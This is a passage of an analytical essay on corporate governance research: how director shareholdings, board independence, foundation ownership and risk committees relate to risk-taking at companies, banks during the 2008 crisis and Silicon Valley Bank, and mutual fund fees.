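Whether directors hold shares or options affects which gambles look attractive to them. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and the board can approve a project that is equally likely to take them to $80 or $10. If the board approves it, a director with 10,000 shares loses $50,000 on average. A director with options to buy 10,000 shares at $50 gains $300,000 if the project succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, because the options can go unused. That director gains $150,000 on average from a project that, on average, reduces the company's value.

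The research on options fits this example. *A Dual Agency View of Board Compensation* (Deutsch, Keil and Laamanen, 2011) studied S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2006 and found that companies took more risk when they gave options to the chief executive, the outside directors or both. Boumosleh (2012) reached a similar conclusion from companies' dividend policies. Options also brought directors' attitude to risk closer to managers', which is awkward if directors are supposed to restrain managers.

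Newer research on total equity pay (shares and options together) suggests the opposite. *Skin in the Game* (Tan, 2025) describes a study of US companies from 2008 to 2021. When the proportion of outside directors' pay that came as equity was one standard deviation higher, the risk of a sudden collapse in the share price was 26% to 28% lower. Companies with a higher proportion also overinvested less, had fewer fraud-related corrections to their accounts and seemed to release bad news sooner.

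The study uses a 2012 Delaware ruling that increased legal scrutiny of directors' pay as a natural experiment. Delaware companies then moved towards paying directors in equity, and their crash risk fell more than that of companies incorporated elsewhere. But the ruling could also have made Delaware directors more careful in general, which would reduce crashes however they were paid.

Both sets of results could be right. American companies had mostly switched from options to shares by the later period, and shares lose value when a gamble fails. Share prices also often crash because managers hid bad news until they no longer could. A board could approve bold projects and still insist on prompt disclosure.

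Bhagat and Bolton found that larger director holdings went with lower risk at the 100 largest US financial institutions. They used a measure called the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) / typical variation in the return

A bank that earns 1%, has 9% capital and has a return that usually varies by 0.5 points has a Z-score of 20. Its return would have to fall by 20 times the usual variation to wipe out its capital. When directors' holdings rose by one standard deviation, the score was 10.6% higher, or about 22 for this bank. But the score includes profits, so the problem with the dollar value of holdings applies here too.

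Tellez and Ponder (2026), in *Board Equity Ownership and Its Impact on Corporate Performance*, report an even larger difference among 2,137 companies worldwide. Share prices were about 51% less volatile where independent directors held more shares than executives did. I would not read much into the size of this difference, because companies where executives hold the most shares are often young and still run by their founders, and such companies tend to be volatile anyway.

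All these measures concern losses to investors or lenders. There is less research on how directors' share ownership affects other people, and its findings are less favorable. Deutsch and Valente, in *The Trouble With Stock Compensation*, used ratings of more than 1,100 US companies from 1998 to 2006. Companies that paid outside directors more in stock had better financial results in later years but scored worse on their treatment of communities, the environment and human rights. The community ratings cover things like charitable giving and local employment, so they are a poor guide to the risk of an accident such as an explosion. Still, the results are what one would expect if owning shares makes directors work harder for shareholders and care less about everyone else.

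### Fund directors who invest their own money

A mutual fund pools many people's savings, and a separate management company usually runs it for a fee. The fund's directors are supposed to protect the investors, including from that company. Fund companies disagree about whether directors should invest in the funds they oversee. Franklin required its fund directors to put a third of their pay into its funds, while other companies let directors decide.

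*Does skin in the game matter* (Cremers, Driessen and colleagues, 2009) found that funds whose directors had little money in them performed significantly worse. The researchers found evidence that directors with little at stake are less committed to investors' interests, and evidence against the alternative explanation that directors know which funds will do well and invest in those.

Two other teams, at about the same time but with different data and definitions of ownership, found less evidence of a link with performance. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2008), in *Directors' Ownership in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, found that directors more often held shares in actively managed funds and in funds with fewer institutional investors. Monitoring is probably more valuable in such funds, since an index fund's manager makes few decisions that need checking and institutions can monitor managers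 themselves. If funds already arrange for directors to own shares where this is most useful, comparing funds with high and low ownership won't show what would happen if every director had to invest.

The fund studies are still some of the better evidence that a personal stake makes directors work harder, but they are easy to misapply to other companies. If bad management costs a fund's investors 1% of their savings, a director with $100,000 in the fund loses $1,000, so the director's interests match those of the people the board is there to protect. Shares in a chemical company align a director with its owners, but not with the people living next to the plant. A director who owned a house downwind of the plant would have a stake closer to the fund director's.

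### Companies that foundations own

Northern Europe has many large companies whose ultimate controllers have no personal stake in them. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) describes how a founder, usually near the end of his or her working life, gives a controlling stake in the company to a nonprofit foundation. In Denmark the gift is irrevocable. The foundation's board then votes those shares, and when a member leaves, the remaining members usually choose the replacement. Nobody outside can remove the board members or buy the company against their will.

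Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Foundation directors receive a fixed fee and rarely, if ever, own shares in the company. At foundations that control listed companies, they earn about a third of what directors of listed companies do. According to Hansmann and Thomsen, earlier studies found that foundation-controlled companies are on average about as profitable as comparable ones with ordinary owners. Standard theory would instead predict lazy oversight from directors paid this way.

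This seriously challenges the idea that only people with money at stake will oversee a company well. The comparison is somewhat imperfect, because founders presumably gave away companies that were already successful, and many Danish companies with ordinary owners also pay their directors fixed fees. But shareholders with money at stake can replace those directors, whereas a foundation's board answers to almost nobody.

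To find out what takes the place of a financial incentive, Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 Danish foundations. They built an index of how far a foundation's structure leads its directors to look at the company as an owner would, with a clear and objective focus on its profits. An earlier version of the paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), called this "managerial distance". Companies performed better where the index was higher. The structures vary a good deal, and Hansmann and Thomsen argue that the companies' current performance is largely not the cause of this variation.

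Hansmann and Thomsen offer two explanations. More distance may stop the company's managers from winning over the foundation's directors, much as an independent nominating committee may keep a chief executive from filling the board with friends. Or it may help the directors see themselves as stand-ins for the founder, whose life's work they have agreed to look after. Hansmann and Thomsen think only the second can explain why these companies do so well, but their data can't clearly separate the two.

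Either way, the index measures attention to profit. A director who thinks like the founder may be as reluctant as any other owner to pay for a safety upgrade that mostly benefits the neighbors. The foundation also has a financial interest, even if its directors don't, because dividends pay for its grants, and higher company earnings let it fund more medical research, for example. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, faces the same tension. A founder might reduce this tension through the choice of who appoints the foundation's board. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, for example, appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882.

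Foundation-owned companies seem to be financially cautious. Thomsen and colleagues found that they borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other companies. Low debt probably explains part of the long survival. It also protects lenders from gambles like those described earlier, but it does not protect people near a dangerous plant. Keeping managers for longer could reflect patience or weak oversight.

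Much of this research comes from people with ties to the foundations. Kuhn and Thomsen (2018) disclose in *Performance Drivers in Foundation-owned Firms* that nine foundations, including those of Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, helped fund the project. Thomsen's professorship is named after the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to Sanders and Thomsen's *Enterprise Foundation Law in a Comparative Perspective*. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but more studies by researchers without them would be welcome.

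Such an owner can act forcefully, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly in obesity drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. In October the company's chairman and six other independent directors announced that they would leave, after failing to agree with the foundation on how much of the board to replace. The foundation controls about three quarters of the votes, so it was very likely to prevail. In November the foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, became the company's chairman.

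The foundation intervened after a commercial setback that was obvious from the share price, and it replaced independent directors with a chairman who had spent years in management. The episode is evidence that a foundation will act to protect the business, but we can infer little from it about whether a foundation would accept lower profits to protect others.

### Too few disasters to compare

The evidence on effort is reasonably encouraging for directors both with and without a stake. A stake seems to make directors more attentive to whatever the stake depends on, and foundations show that people without one can still oversee a company competently. The data contain too few catastrophes to show which kind of director is better at preventing them.

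Suppose each company has a 0.1% chance a year of a disaster that mostly harms outsiders. The 110 Danish companies would have about one disaster between them over ten years, and Bhagat and Bolton's 15,000 observations would include about 15. If large shareholdings doubled the danger, about ten of those 15 disasters would occur in the half of companies with larger holdings. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time, so even a study that large could easily miss a doubling of the danger.

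Hansmann and Thomsen's second explanation offers some hope for bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no equity in the company. If foundation directors work hard because they identify with the job the founder gave them, trustees whose job is to prevent disasters might work equally hard. But trustees would get much less feedback than foundation directors, who see every quarter whether the company is making money, so they could neglect a rare danger for their entire time in office and never find out.

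## Bank boards in the 2008 financial crisis and after

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 is unusually useful for studying boards because it hit hundreds of companies with different boards at once. Researchers could measure each board's characteristics at the end of 2006 and then see which companies lost the most. But banks are a difficult case for testing independence, because a director who serves a bank's shareholders well may harm everyone else.

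### Who bears the risk at a bank

Banks borrow far more than other companies. De Haan and Vlahu (2013), in *Corporate governance of banks*, put a typical bank's leverage at about 10, meaning its assets are worth roughly ten times what shareholders have put at risk. Much of the borrowed money comes from depositors. A public insurance scheme repays most of them if the bank fails, so these depositors have little reason to find out how risky their bank is or to demand more interest from a risky one. Lenders to the largest banks may also expect the government to step in if one fails.

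Suppose a bank has $100 billion in safe loans, funded by $94 billion in insured deposits and $6 billion in shareholders' equity. It could swap the loans for riskier assets that are equally likely to be worth $108 billion or $88 billion.

| $ billion | Safe loans | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average if it gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 108 | 88 | 98 |
| Shareholders get | 6 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
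| Depositors get | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Insurance scheme pays | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The gamble loses $2 billion on average, but shareholders gain $1 billion because the insurance scheme bears most of the loss when the gamble fails. Depositors are safe either way, so they don't object. If the bank had $20 billion of equity and $80 billion of deposits, shareholders would get $28 billion or $8 billion, an average of $18 billion, so they would turn the gamble down.

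A bank's failure can also bring down other banks. De Haan and Vlahu cite an estimate that resolving a banking crisis has cost governments about 13% of a year's national output on average, and a bank's owners don't take this cost into account.

Bank executives, like those at other companies, may want less risk than shareholders do. A board that pushes them to serve shareholders' interests could therefore make the bank riskier. In slides about the crisis, Stulz (2012) notes there is no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk, and asks why Congress included governance measures in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis.

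### Lower returns where boards were more independent

*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) covers 296 banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, all with more than $10 billion in assets. It measures share returns from January 2007 to September 2008, just before the biggest government rescues began. The average company's shares lost 29%. Companies with a proportion of independent directors ten percentage points higher had returns about four points lower, after adjusting for country, industry, size, debt and 2006 returns.

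The study counted every director who was not a full-time employee as independent. A director who was also the bank's outside lawyer would qualify, so the result is about non-employee directors in general.

One explanation is that independent directors had pushed for more risk during the boom. Erkens and colleagues tested this using two measures from before the crisis, a company's estimated chance of defaulting within a year and the volatility of its share price. Neither was significantly related to board independence, though the estimate for default risk was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Both measures were higher at companies where institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds, held more of the shares. Pressure for risk may therefore have come more from these investors than from independent directors.

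Erkens and colleagues found better support for a second explanation, which is that companies with more independent boards sold more new shares during the crisis. Fifty-seven of the companies sold new shares, raising 2% of their assets on average. The link between independence and the amount raised held even after the researchers allowed for how much each company had written off on bad assets. When they left out the 57 companies, the estimated effect of independence on returns shrank by almost three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. This evidence is only suggestive. The new estimate is so imprecise that the original effect could still be there, and companies that sell shares in a crisis tend to be those with the most losses still to come.

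New equity can hurt existing shareholders even if the bank sells the shares at a fair price. Suppose the bank in the example has already taken the gamble but doesn't yet know the result. The existing shares are worth $7 billion on average. The bank now sells $6 billion of new shares and keeps the cash, so its assets will be worth $114 billion or $94 billion. After repaying the $94 billion of deposits, the old and new shareholders together will have $20 billion or nothing, an average of $10 billion. The new investors need a stake worth the $6 billion they paid, so the old shareholders' stake falls from $7 billion to $4 billion. The insurance scheme gains the $3 billion they lose, because it no longer has to pay if the gamble fails.

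Any lenders without insurance would share this gain. Market prices in the crisis moved as in the example. In the three days around the announcement of a share sale, the company's shares fell by 2.3% relative to the world market, and the annual price of insuring its debt against default fell by about 0.04% of the amount insured. This second fall was small, but a share sale can also signal that a company expects more losses, which would push the price of insurance up.

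Companies that raised more equity were somewhat less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis, although the evidence for this is weak. Their shares did no better than those of similar companies through the end of 2009.

At least some of the loss to shareholders probably protected creditors and taxpayers, so the low returns do not show that independent boards oversaw risk badly. The directors may not have intended to protect them, since regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital and a bank that is running short has few other options.

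The negative relation between board independence and returns also doesn't appear in every study. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) estimated the relation in several ways for US banks. Their estimates were always negative but often statistically insignificant. They cite Cornett and colleagues (2010), who studied about 300 US banks and found that those with more independent boards did better in the crisis.

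### Boards that served shareholders, and directors who knew finance

*Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) used a broader rating of how well a board's structure suited shareholders. Among large banks around the world, those with more shareholder-friendly boards generally had worse returns between July 2007 and December 2008. The banks whose shares had risen most in 2006 also tended to fall most in the crisis. Beltratti and Stulz suggest that investors had rewarded certain risks before the crisis, and that boards more responsive to investors took more of them.

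The risk measures fit this account fairly well. According to the journal version, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), banks with shareholder-friendly boards were no less risky before the crisis and cut their lending more during it. According to Stulz's slides, these banks were also closer to default in 2006. Erkens and colleagues found something different, but a board can be independent without having the other features that shareholders like.

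Banks' main protection was financial, and those with more capital, more deposits and less fragile short-term funding did better. In a parallel to the finding about share sales, an early draft of Beltratti and Stulz's paper also reports that banks in countries with powerful supervisors had worse returns, perhaps because the supervisors made them raise capital at shareholders' expense.

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis, performed slightly better at the time, and then did much worse when the crisis came. This is almost the opposite of the view of many reformers, who blamed the crisis on directors who did not understand what their banks were buying. In a 2010 draft of the paper, Minton and colleagues found that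 the link between expertise and poor results in the crisis was stronger at larger banks, while the results for independence were mixed. In another 2010 version, they reported that market measures of risk were lower at financial companies with more independent directors.

European results on expertise conflict with each other.

| Study | Banks | Where directors had more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Minton and colleagues | US bank holding companies | More risk before the crisis, worse results in it |
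| Fernandes, Farinha and colleagues | 72 listed European banks | Better share returns in the crisis |
| Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck | 200 German cooperative banks, 2004–2009 | More risk, no better performance |

Fernandes and colleagues, in *Supervisory Boards, Financial Crisis and Bank Performance*, took banking experience into account and also found worse returns at banks with more independent boards. Froneberg and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, attribute the extra risk at the cooperative banks to overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on their supervisory boards.

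Experts probably make a board better at pursuing whatever goal it already has. A former banker who wants to protect depositors will notice a dangerous portfolio sooner than a retired judge would. But if the same banker wants higher returns, he might feel able to approve a complicated investment that the judge would reject. This may be why the gold-mining companies with financially educated directors hedged better while the American banks took more risk. Hedging a known risk served the mining companies' shareholders, whereas the banks' shareholders could gain from risk-taking.

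Yeh, Chung and Liu (2011), in *Committee Independence and Financial Institution Performance during the 2007–08 Credit Crunch*, studied board committees instead of whole boards at the 20 largest listed financial institutions in each of eight countries. Institutions with more independent audit and risk committees performed better during the crisis. The independence of pay and nominating committees made no significant difference.

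This result fits the evidence that independent audit committees reduce financial misconduct, but it is weaker than it looks because audit committees in the data were already 97% independent on average, which left little variation to study. France was the outlier. Its audit committees were only 51% independent, and its institutions had the worst average share returns of the eight countries in 2007 and 2008. Unlike the analysis by Erkens and colleagues, the main comparison did not control for differences between countries, so anything else that hurt French banks could explain part of the result.

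### Did prestigious directors cause the crisis?

Swan and Leisen make the much stronger claim that prestigious independent directors helped cause the crisis. UNSW BusinessThink's *Did independent directors cause the subprime crisis?* describes their study of 890 US banks from 2000 to 2015. They found that chief executives with strong performance incentives took less risk when about half of the directors were independent, and more risk as that share rose. In their account, very independent boards judged performance poorly and shortened the tenure of good and bad chief executives alike. Executives who did not expect to stay long sought quick profits from subprime loans, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit.

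Swan also says in the article that there is "no direct evidence" that more independent directors affect performance. The case therefore depends on every step of the indirect argument, and other research casts doubt on two of them. Guo and Masulis found that CEO dismissals depended more on results after stock exchange rules forced companies to add independent directors. Erkens and colleagues found no significant link between independence and risk before the crisis.

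The timing is another problem. New exchange rules made American boards more independent between 2002 and 2005, and subprime lending grew in the same years, so the two would have risen together even if they were unrelated.

If board independence were a major cause, countries with very independent boards should also have suffered badly, but the country averages from Erkens and colleagues' data show no such pattern.

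| Country | Companies | Average share of independent directors | Average share return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 15 | 93% | −17% |
| Canada | 13 | 87% | −3% |
| United States | 125 | 85% | −32% |
| Germany | 19 | 72% | −28% |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 64% | −36% |

Canadian boards were slightly more independent than American ones, and their companies lost almost nothing. This shows that highly independent boards were not enough to cause heavy losses. It doesn't show that independence is harmless, because countries differ in many other ways, such as their housing markets and regulation. Losses also varied greatly within countries. By January 2008, Citigroup had lost $18 billion on subprime mortgages and JPMorgan Chase had lost $1.3 billion, although the same exchange rules required both to have a majority of independent directors.

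Swan and Leisen offer better evidence when they report that US banks rescued by taxpayers had especially high proportions of prestigious independent directors. Adams had already found that rescued financial companies had more independent boards than those that were not rescued. Vallascas, Mollah and Keasey (2017), in *Does the Impact of Board Independence on Large Bank Risks Change...?*, found that large banks worldwide with more independent boards in 2006 later received more public money relative to their size. This also held among US banks alone.

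However, taking public money is an imperfect sign of failure. In October 2008 the US Treasury pressed nine large banks to accept capital, though some said they did not need it. A bank that expects more losses can also be acting cautiously when it takes government capital, just as when it sells new shares. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that independent directors did not prevent the crisis, and it gives little reason to think they caused it.

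### Risk officers who can go around the chief executive

A chief risk officer, the executive in charge of measuring and limiting a bank's risks, can follow a large bank's trades, which directors who meet a few times a year cannot do. But according to Aebi and colleagues, most banks before the crisis had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer and had no influence on strategy.

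Aebi and colleagues tested whether banks' performance in the crisis depended on whom the risk officer reported to. Their sample was 372 US banks, with detailed information on 85 of the larger ones, whose shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. With other differences held constant, stock returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported directly to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity showed the same pattern. Having a risk officer among the top executives made no significant difference by itself.

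These estimated effects are very large. They imply that $100 of shares would have shrunk to about $98 at a bank whose risk officer reported to the board, and to about $46 at one whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. But only seven of the 85 banks had the first arrangement and only six had the second, so a couple of unusual banks could have produced much of the gap. The reporting line may also be more a sign of caution than a cause of it, since a board that worries about risk is more likely to want reports from the risk officer.

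The results suggest that a risk committee is worth having only if it is active. Banks with a risk committee that rarely met did worse than banks without one, but each extra meeting in 2006 was associated with a return about five percentage points higher. On these numbers, a committee had to meet about six or seven times a year for its bank to do as well as one without a committee. The average committee met four times. Frequent meetings are probably a sign of an engaged board, so simply scheduling more of them might not help.

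In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent a bank's risk management was, using measures such as whether the risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Aebi and colleagues summarize an early version, which covered 74 large US banks. Banks with a high score in 2006 held fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities, traded fewer derivatives and had fewer bad loans, and their shares had less downside risk in the crisis. The published study found that banks with higher scores also had less tail risk from 1995 to 2010.

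The finding on the index is more convincing than the one on the reporting line because it has a plausible mechanism. A bank that bought fewer bad mortgages would lose less when they failed. But cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and avoid bad mortgages, so the index could partly measure the bank's culture.

Strong risk officers may be unpopular with shareholders in good years. Aebi and colleagues point out that a risk officer who insisted on caution during the boom would have lowered the bank's returns relative to its rivals and might have hurt its share price. A board that judged its risk officer by the share price would have been tempted to overrule the officer's warnings when they mattered most.

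After the crisis, Dodd-Frank required US bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (2021), Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues found that most of the affected banks had a risk committee before the law. Banks with these committees were not safer in the crisis and did not perform better, and adding a committee between 2003 and 2018 did not reduce a bank's risk on average.

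Stulz and colleagues argue that this is to be expected if the committee works for shareholders. Such a committee checks that the bank's risk measures are reliable and that it takes as much risk as shareholders want, which could mean more risk or less. One of the researchers chairs a bank's board and another consults for financial institutions, so they may be inclined to doubt the value of new rules. But their finding fits Aebi and colleagues' result that a committee alone did not help.

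Specific practices might matter more than having a committee. *Risk governance* reports that US banks performed better and had less tail risk after their boards adopted risk appetite practices, in which directors set how much risk of each kind the bank may take. However, regulators had pushed banks to adopt these practices and tightened many other rules in the same years, so the practices may not have caused the improvement.

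### Did directors change after 2009, or did regulators?

Bank regulators responded to the crisis by asking more of independent directors. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, told boards to consider depositors as well as shareholders. It also recommended that outside directors at large banks meet the chief risk officer without other executives present. The European Union limited how many board seats a bank director could hold.

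Vallascas and colleagues tested whether board independence began to reduce risk after these changes. They followed 262 large banks in 45 countries from 2004 to 2014 and compared each bank with itself over time. Their measures of risk included the volatility of the bank's share price and its average loss on the worst 5% of trading days. Through 2009, independence had no significant relation to any of the measures. After 2009, banks with more independent boards took less risk by every measure.

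The change appeared only at the 54 banks that had received public capital. At those banks, more independent boards were associated with steadier profits but not with more capital. At the other banks, board independence still had no significant relation to overall risk after 2009, though banks with more independent boards built up capital faster.

The change did not appear at the other banks, so the crisis probably did not teach independent directors in general to be careful. Rescued banks differed mainly in how closely regulators, politicians and the press were watching them. Supervisors can reject a new bank director or remove a sitting one, so directors at these banks had strong personal reasons to be careful. This suggests that the directors were responding to a change in outside pressure.

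Part of the change may be recovery. Banks with more independent boards had needed larger rescues, so their risk may have had further to fall once the crisis ended. Vallascas and colleagues still found the change after trying several ways to address endogeneity, but they concede that a causal effect is hard to prove.

Interviews support the idea that regulators work through the board. Stulz and colleagues interviewed 20 risk committee chairs, who said regulatory matters were a large part of their work. Many dealt directly with bank supervisors, sometimes without the chief executive. The paper also cites Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), who found that banks take less risk when supervisors give them more attention. An independent director may therefore be most useful as someone a supervisor can talk to and hold responsible, provided the supervisor knows what to ask for and insists on getting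 it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors, failed in March 2023. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They took out over $40 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

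On paper, the bank had most of the safeguards reformers had asked for after 2008, including a board made up mostly of outsiders and a board risk committee. But it had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while interest rates were rising fast.

In an April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve concluded that management had not given the directors adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the directors had not held management to account. When the bank's models showed too much exposure to interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the exposure. Executives' pay depended on short-term profits and not on any measure of risk. Even an independent board would have underestimated the bank's risk if it relied on management's figures.

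The review also criticized the Federal Reserve. When the bank failed, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. Supervisors had criticized the board's oversight and the bank's risk management in 2022 but had not forced the bank to fix the problems in time. The review partly blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision after the 2018 law. Strong supervision may have made directors more careful at the rescued banks, but at this bank both supervisors and directors acted too slowly.

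Regulators then guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, including those above the insurance limit, but did not protect its shareholders. The guarantee limited the panic, though it may also have led large depositors at other banks to conclude that they don't need to check how safe their bank is. If so, directors will face even less pressure from depositors to limit risk.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure alone is weak evidence about boards, especially since many other banks had made the same bet on interest rates. In an early version of *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (journal version 2024), Jiang, Matvos and colleagues estimated that about 10% of US banks had larger unrecorded losses than Silicon Valley Bank. It differed from most banks in its dependence on uninsured deposits, which only about 1% of banks relied on more heavily. Most of the banks with larger losses survived,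 and some of their boards may have overseen risk no better than Silicon Valley Bank's did.

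## Mutual fund directors, fees and conflicts of interest

A mutual fund's directors have a simpler job than a bank's. Their main task is to make sure the company running the fund treats investors fairly and doesn't overcharge them. They can easily look up what other funds charge, and they decide every year whether to keep paying that company. If independent directors can restrain anyone, the effect should be visible in mutual funds.

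### Who works for whom

Most American mutual funds have no employees. The management company, called the adviser, creates the fund, chooses its investments, sells it to the public and supplies its officers. The fund pays the adviser a percentage of its assets each year. The adviser also appoints the fund's first board, often choosing people who already oversee its other funds, according to *Board Overlaps in Mutual Fund Families*.

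An adviser that charges 0.6% a year on a $10 billion fund earns $60 million. If the directors negotiate the fee down to 0.5%, investors keep $10 million a year that would have gone to the adviser. But someone with $10,000 in the fund saves only $10 a year, so hardly any investor would fight for the cut, and the directors are supposed to negotiate on behalf of them all.

The Investment Company Act of 1940 requires at least 40% of a fund's directors to be independent, but most funds need a majority because the SEC makes that a condition of several exemptions they rely on. The act is stricter than stock exchange rules in one respect, since a director who owns any shares in the adviser doesn't qualify as independent. The SEC calls independent directors "disinterested", meaning that they have no ties to the adviser, though they may own shares in the fund itself.

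After the first two years, the adviser's contract lapses unless the fund renews it each year with the approval of a majority of the independent directors. The adviser must give those directors the information they need to judge the terms. The board can also end the contract at any time, without penalty, on 60 days' notice.

### When a fee is too high

In 1970 Congress added section 36(b) to the act, which gives advisers a fiduciary duty over their fees and lets investors sue advisers who breach it. The courts took their test from a 1982 case, *Gartenberg v. Merrill Lynch*. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, an adviser is liable only if its fee is "so disproportionately large" that it bears no reasonable relationship to the services and could not have come from arm's-length bargaining. Judges consider the quality of the service, the adviser's profits, the fees of similar funds and how carefully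 the independent directors did their work.

The Supreme Court reviewed this test in *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010). Investors had complained that an adviser charged its own funds about twice as much as outside clients such as pension funds. An appeals court had rejected *Gartenberg* and ruled against them, reasoning that an adviser who is honest with the directors may charge whatever the market will bear. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the *Gartenberg* standard, as SCOTUSblog's *Court Adopts Flexible Gartenberg Standard* reports. The Court also told judges to defer to a well-informed board that followed a careful process, even if they would have set a lower fee.

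A fee can therefore be well above what a tough negotiator would get and still be legal. As with the duty of oversight in Delaware, the law mostly rewards directors for following a good process. Comparing fees across funds doesn't fully solve the problem either, because if every board accepts 0.8% when 0.6% would do, no fund's fee will look out of line. The Supreme Court made a similar point when it warned judges not to rely too heavily on what other funds charge.

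### The fight over independent chairs

In 2004, after a series of trading scandals, the SEC adopted rules requiring funds that relied on its exemptions to have an independent chair and a board that was at least 75% independent. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in 2006 a federal appeals court struck down both requirements. According to the SEC's *Investment Company Governance Technical Amendments* (2026), the court objected that the agency had relied on material that the public never had a chance to comment on. The court did not decide whether independent chairs help investors. The SEC deleted the two requirements from its rulebook in August 2026.

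Other parts of the 2004 reform survived. Independent directors must choose any new independent directors and meet every quarter without insiders, and they must have the authority to hire their own staff and experts. These rules address several weaknesses of ordinary corporate boards, at least formally.

Most funds adopted the 75% standard even though the courts had blocked it. *Director Connections in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Calluzzo 2016) reports that the share of fund boards with more than 75% independent directors rose from 46% in 1996 to 88% in 2008. The Independent Directors Council's *Overview of Mutual Fund Governance* reports that 88% of boards have an independent chair or lead independent director. One reason may be that funds expect an independent chair to help them in court, a motive mentioned in Fund Directions' *Two decades after SEC tried to require them, independent board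 chairs are*. Older studies are more useful because fund boards now differ so little in their independence.

### Fees and failing funds

Tufano and Sevick (1997), in *Board structure and fee-setting in the US mutual fund industry*, examined funds from the 50 largest sponsors in 1992. Investors paid lower fees where boards were smaller and had a larger proportion of independent directors. They also found some evidence that fees were higher where the independent directors were better paid.

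Fees were also lower where the directors sat on the boards of many of the sponsor's other funds. Corporate directors with many seats seem to be weaker monitors, but the funds in one family share an adviser, so directors who oversee all of them learn about the same company and can bargain over all its fees at once. Reverse causation is a concern with all these results, because an adviser that already charges low fees has little to fear from an independent board and may be more willing to appoint one.

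After the court's decision, the SEC's chief economist reviewed this research in a memo, *Literature Review on Independent Mutual Fund Chairs and Directors* (Spatt, 2006). Spatt concluded that more independent boards were more likely to negotiate lower fees, merge poorly performing funds quickly and protect investors from abusive trading. Industry-wide comparisons, however, gave much less consistent results. Ferris and Yan (2007), for example, found that board independence barely predicted how well a fund company was governed. Companies with independent chairs or more independent boards did not perform better and were no less likely to be involved in a scandal.

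The lack of a link with performance is weak evidence against independent boards, because luck has a large effect on returns. Suppose similar funds' returns typically vary by 5 percentage points a year and a good board adds 0.1 points. A researcher with one year of data would need about 20,000 funds with good boards and 20,000 without to have even a 50% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more funds than exist. Fees are easier to study because they are known exactly.

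Mergers are a better test of whether directors put investors first. If a fund keeps doing badly, its investors may benefit when another company's fund absorbs it, but its directors usually lose their seats. *An Analysis of the Determinants and Shareholder Wealth Effects of Mutual Fund Mergers* (Jayaraman, Khorana and Nelling, 2001) found that investors in absorbed funds got better performance and lower expenses after a merger. Investors in the absorbing fund did worse, but a different board was responsible for protecting them.

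Khorana, Tufano and Wedge (2007), in *Board Structure, Mergers and Shareholder Wealth*, studied fund mergers between 1999 and 2001. Underperforming funds were more likely to merge into another company's fund when their boards had a higher share of independent trustees. The effect was strongest when every trustee was independent, rather than at the 75% the SEC wanted to require. Higher-paid boards were less likely to approve such mergers, presumably because they had more to lose.

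Trustees may find it hard to discuss replacing the adviser while one of its executives is in the room, which could explain the difference between boards that are 75% independent and those that are 100% independent. But the quarterly meetings without insiders should help with that. Funds with fully independent boards may also have been unusual in other ways, such as having an adviser that wanted to leave the business.

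### Hiring old acquaintances

Independent directors often know the adviser already. *Business Networks, Corporate Governance, and Contracting in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Kuhnen, 2009) found that directors and advisers are more likely to hire each other the more they have worked together before. Kuhnen found no evidence that closer ties led to better or worse outcomes for investors, even though this hiring pattern looks like favoritism. Two effects could cancel out, since directors may go easier on an adviser they know but also be better at picking a competent one.

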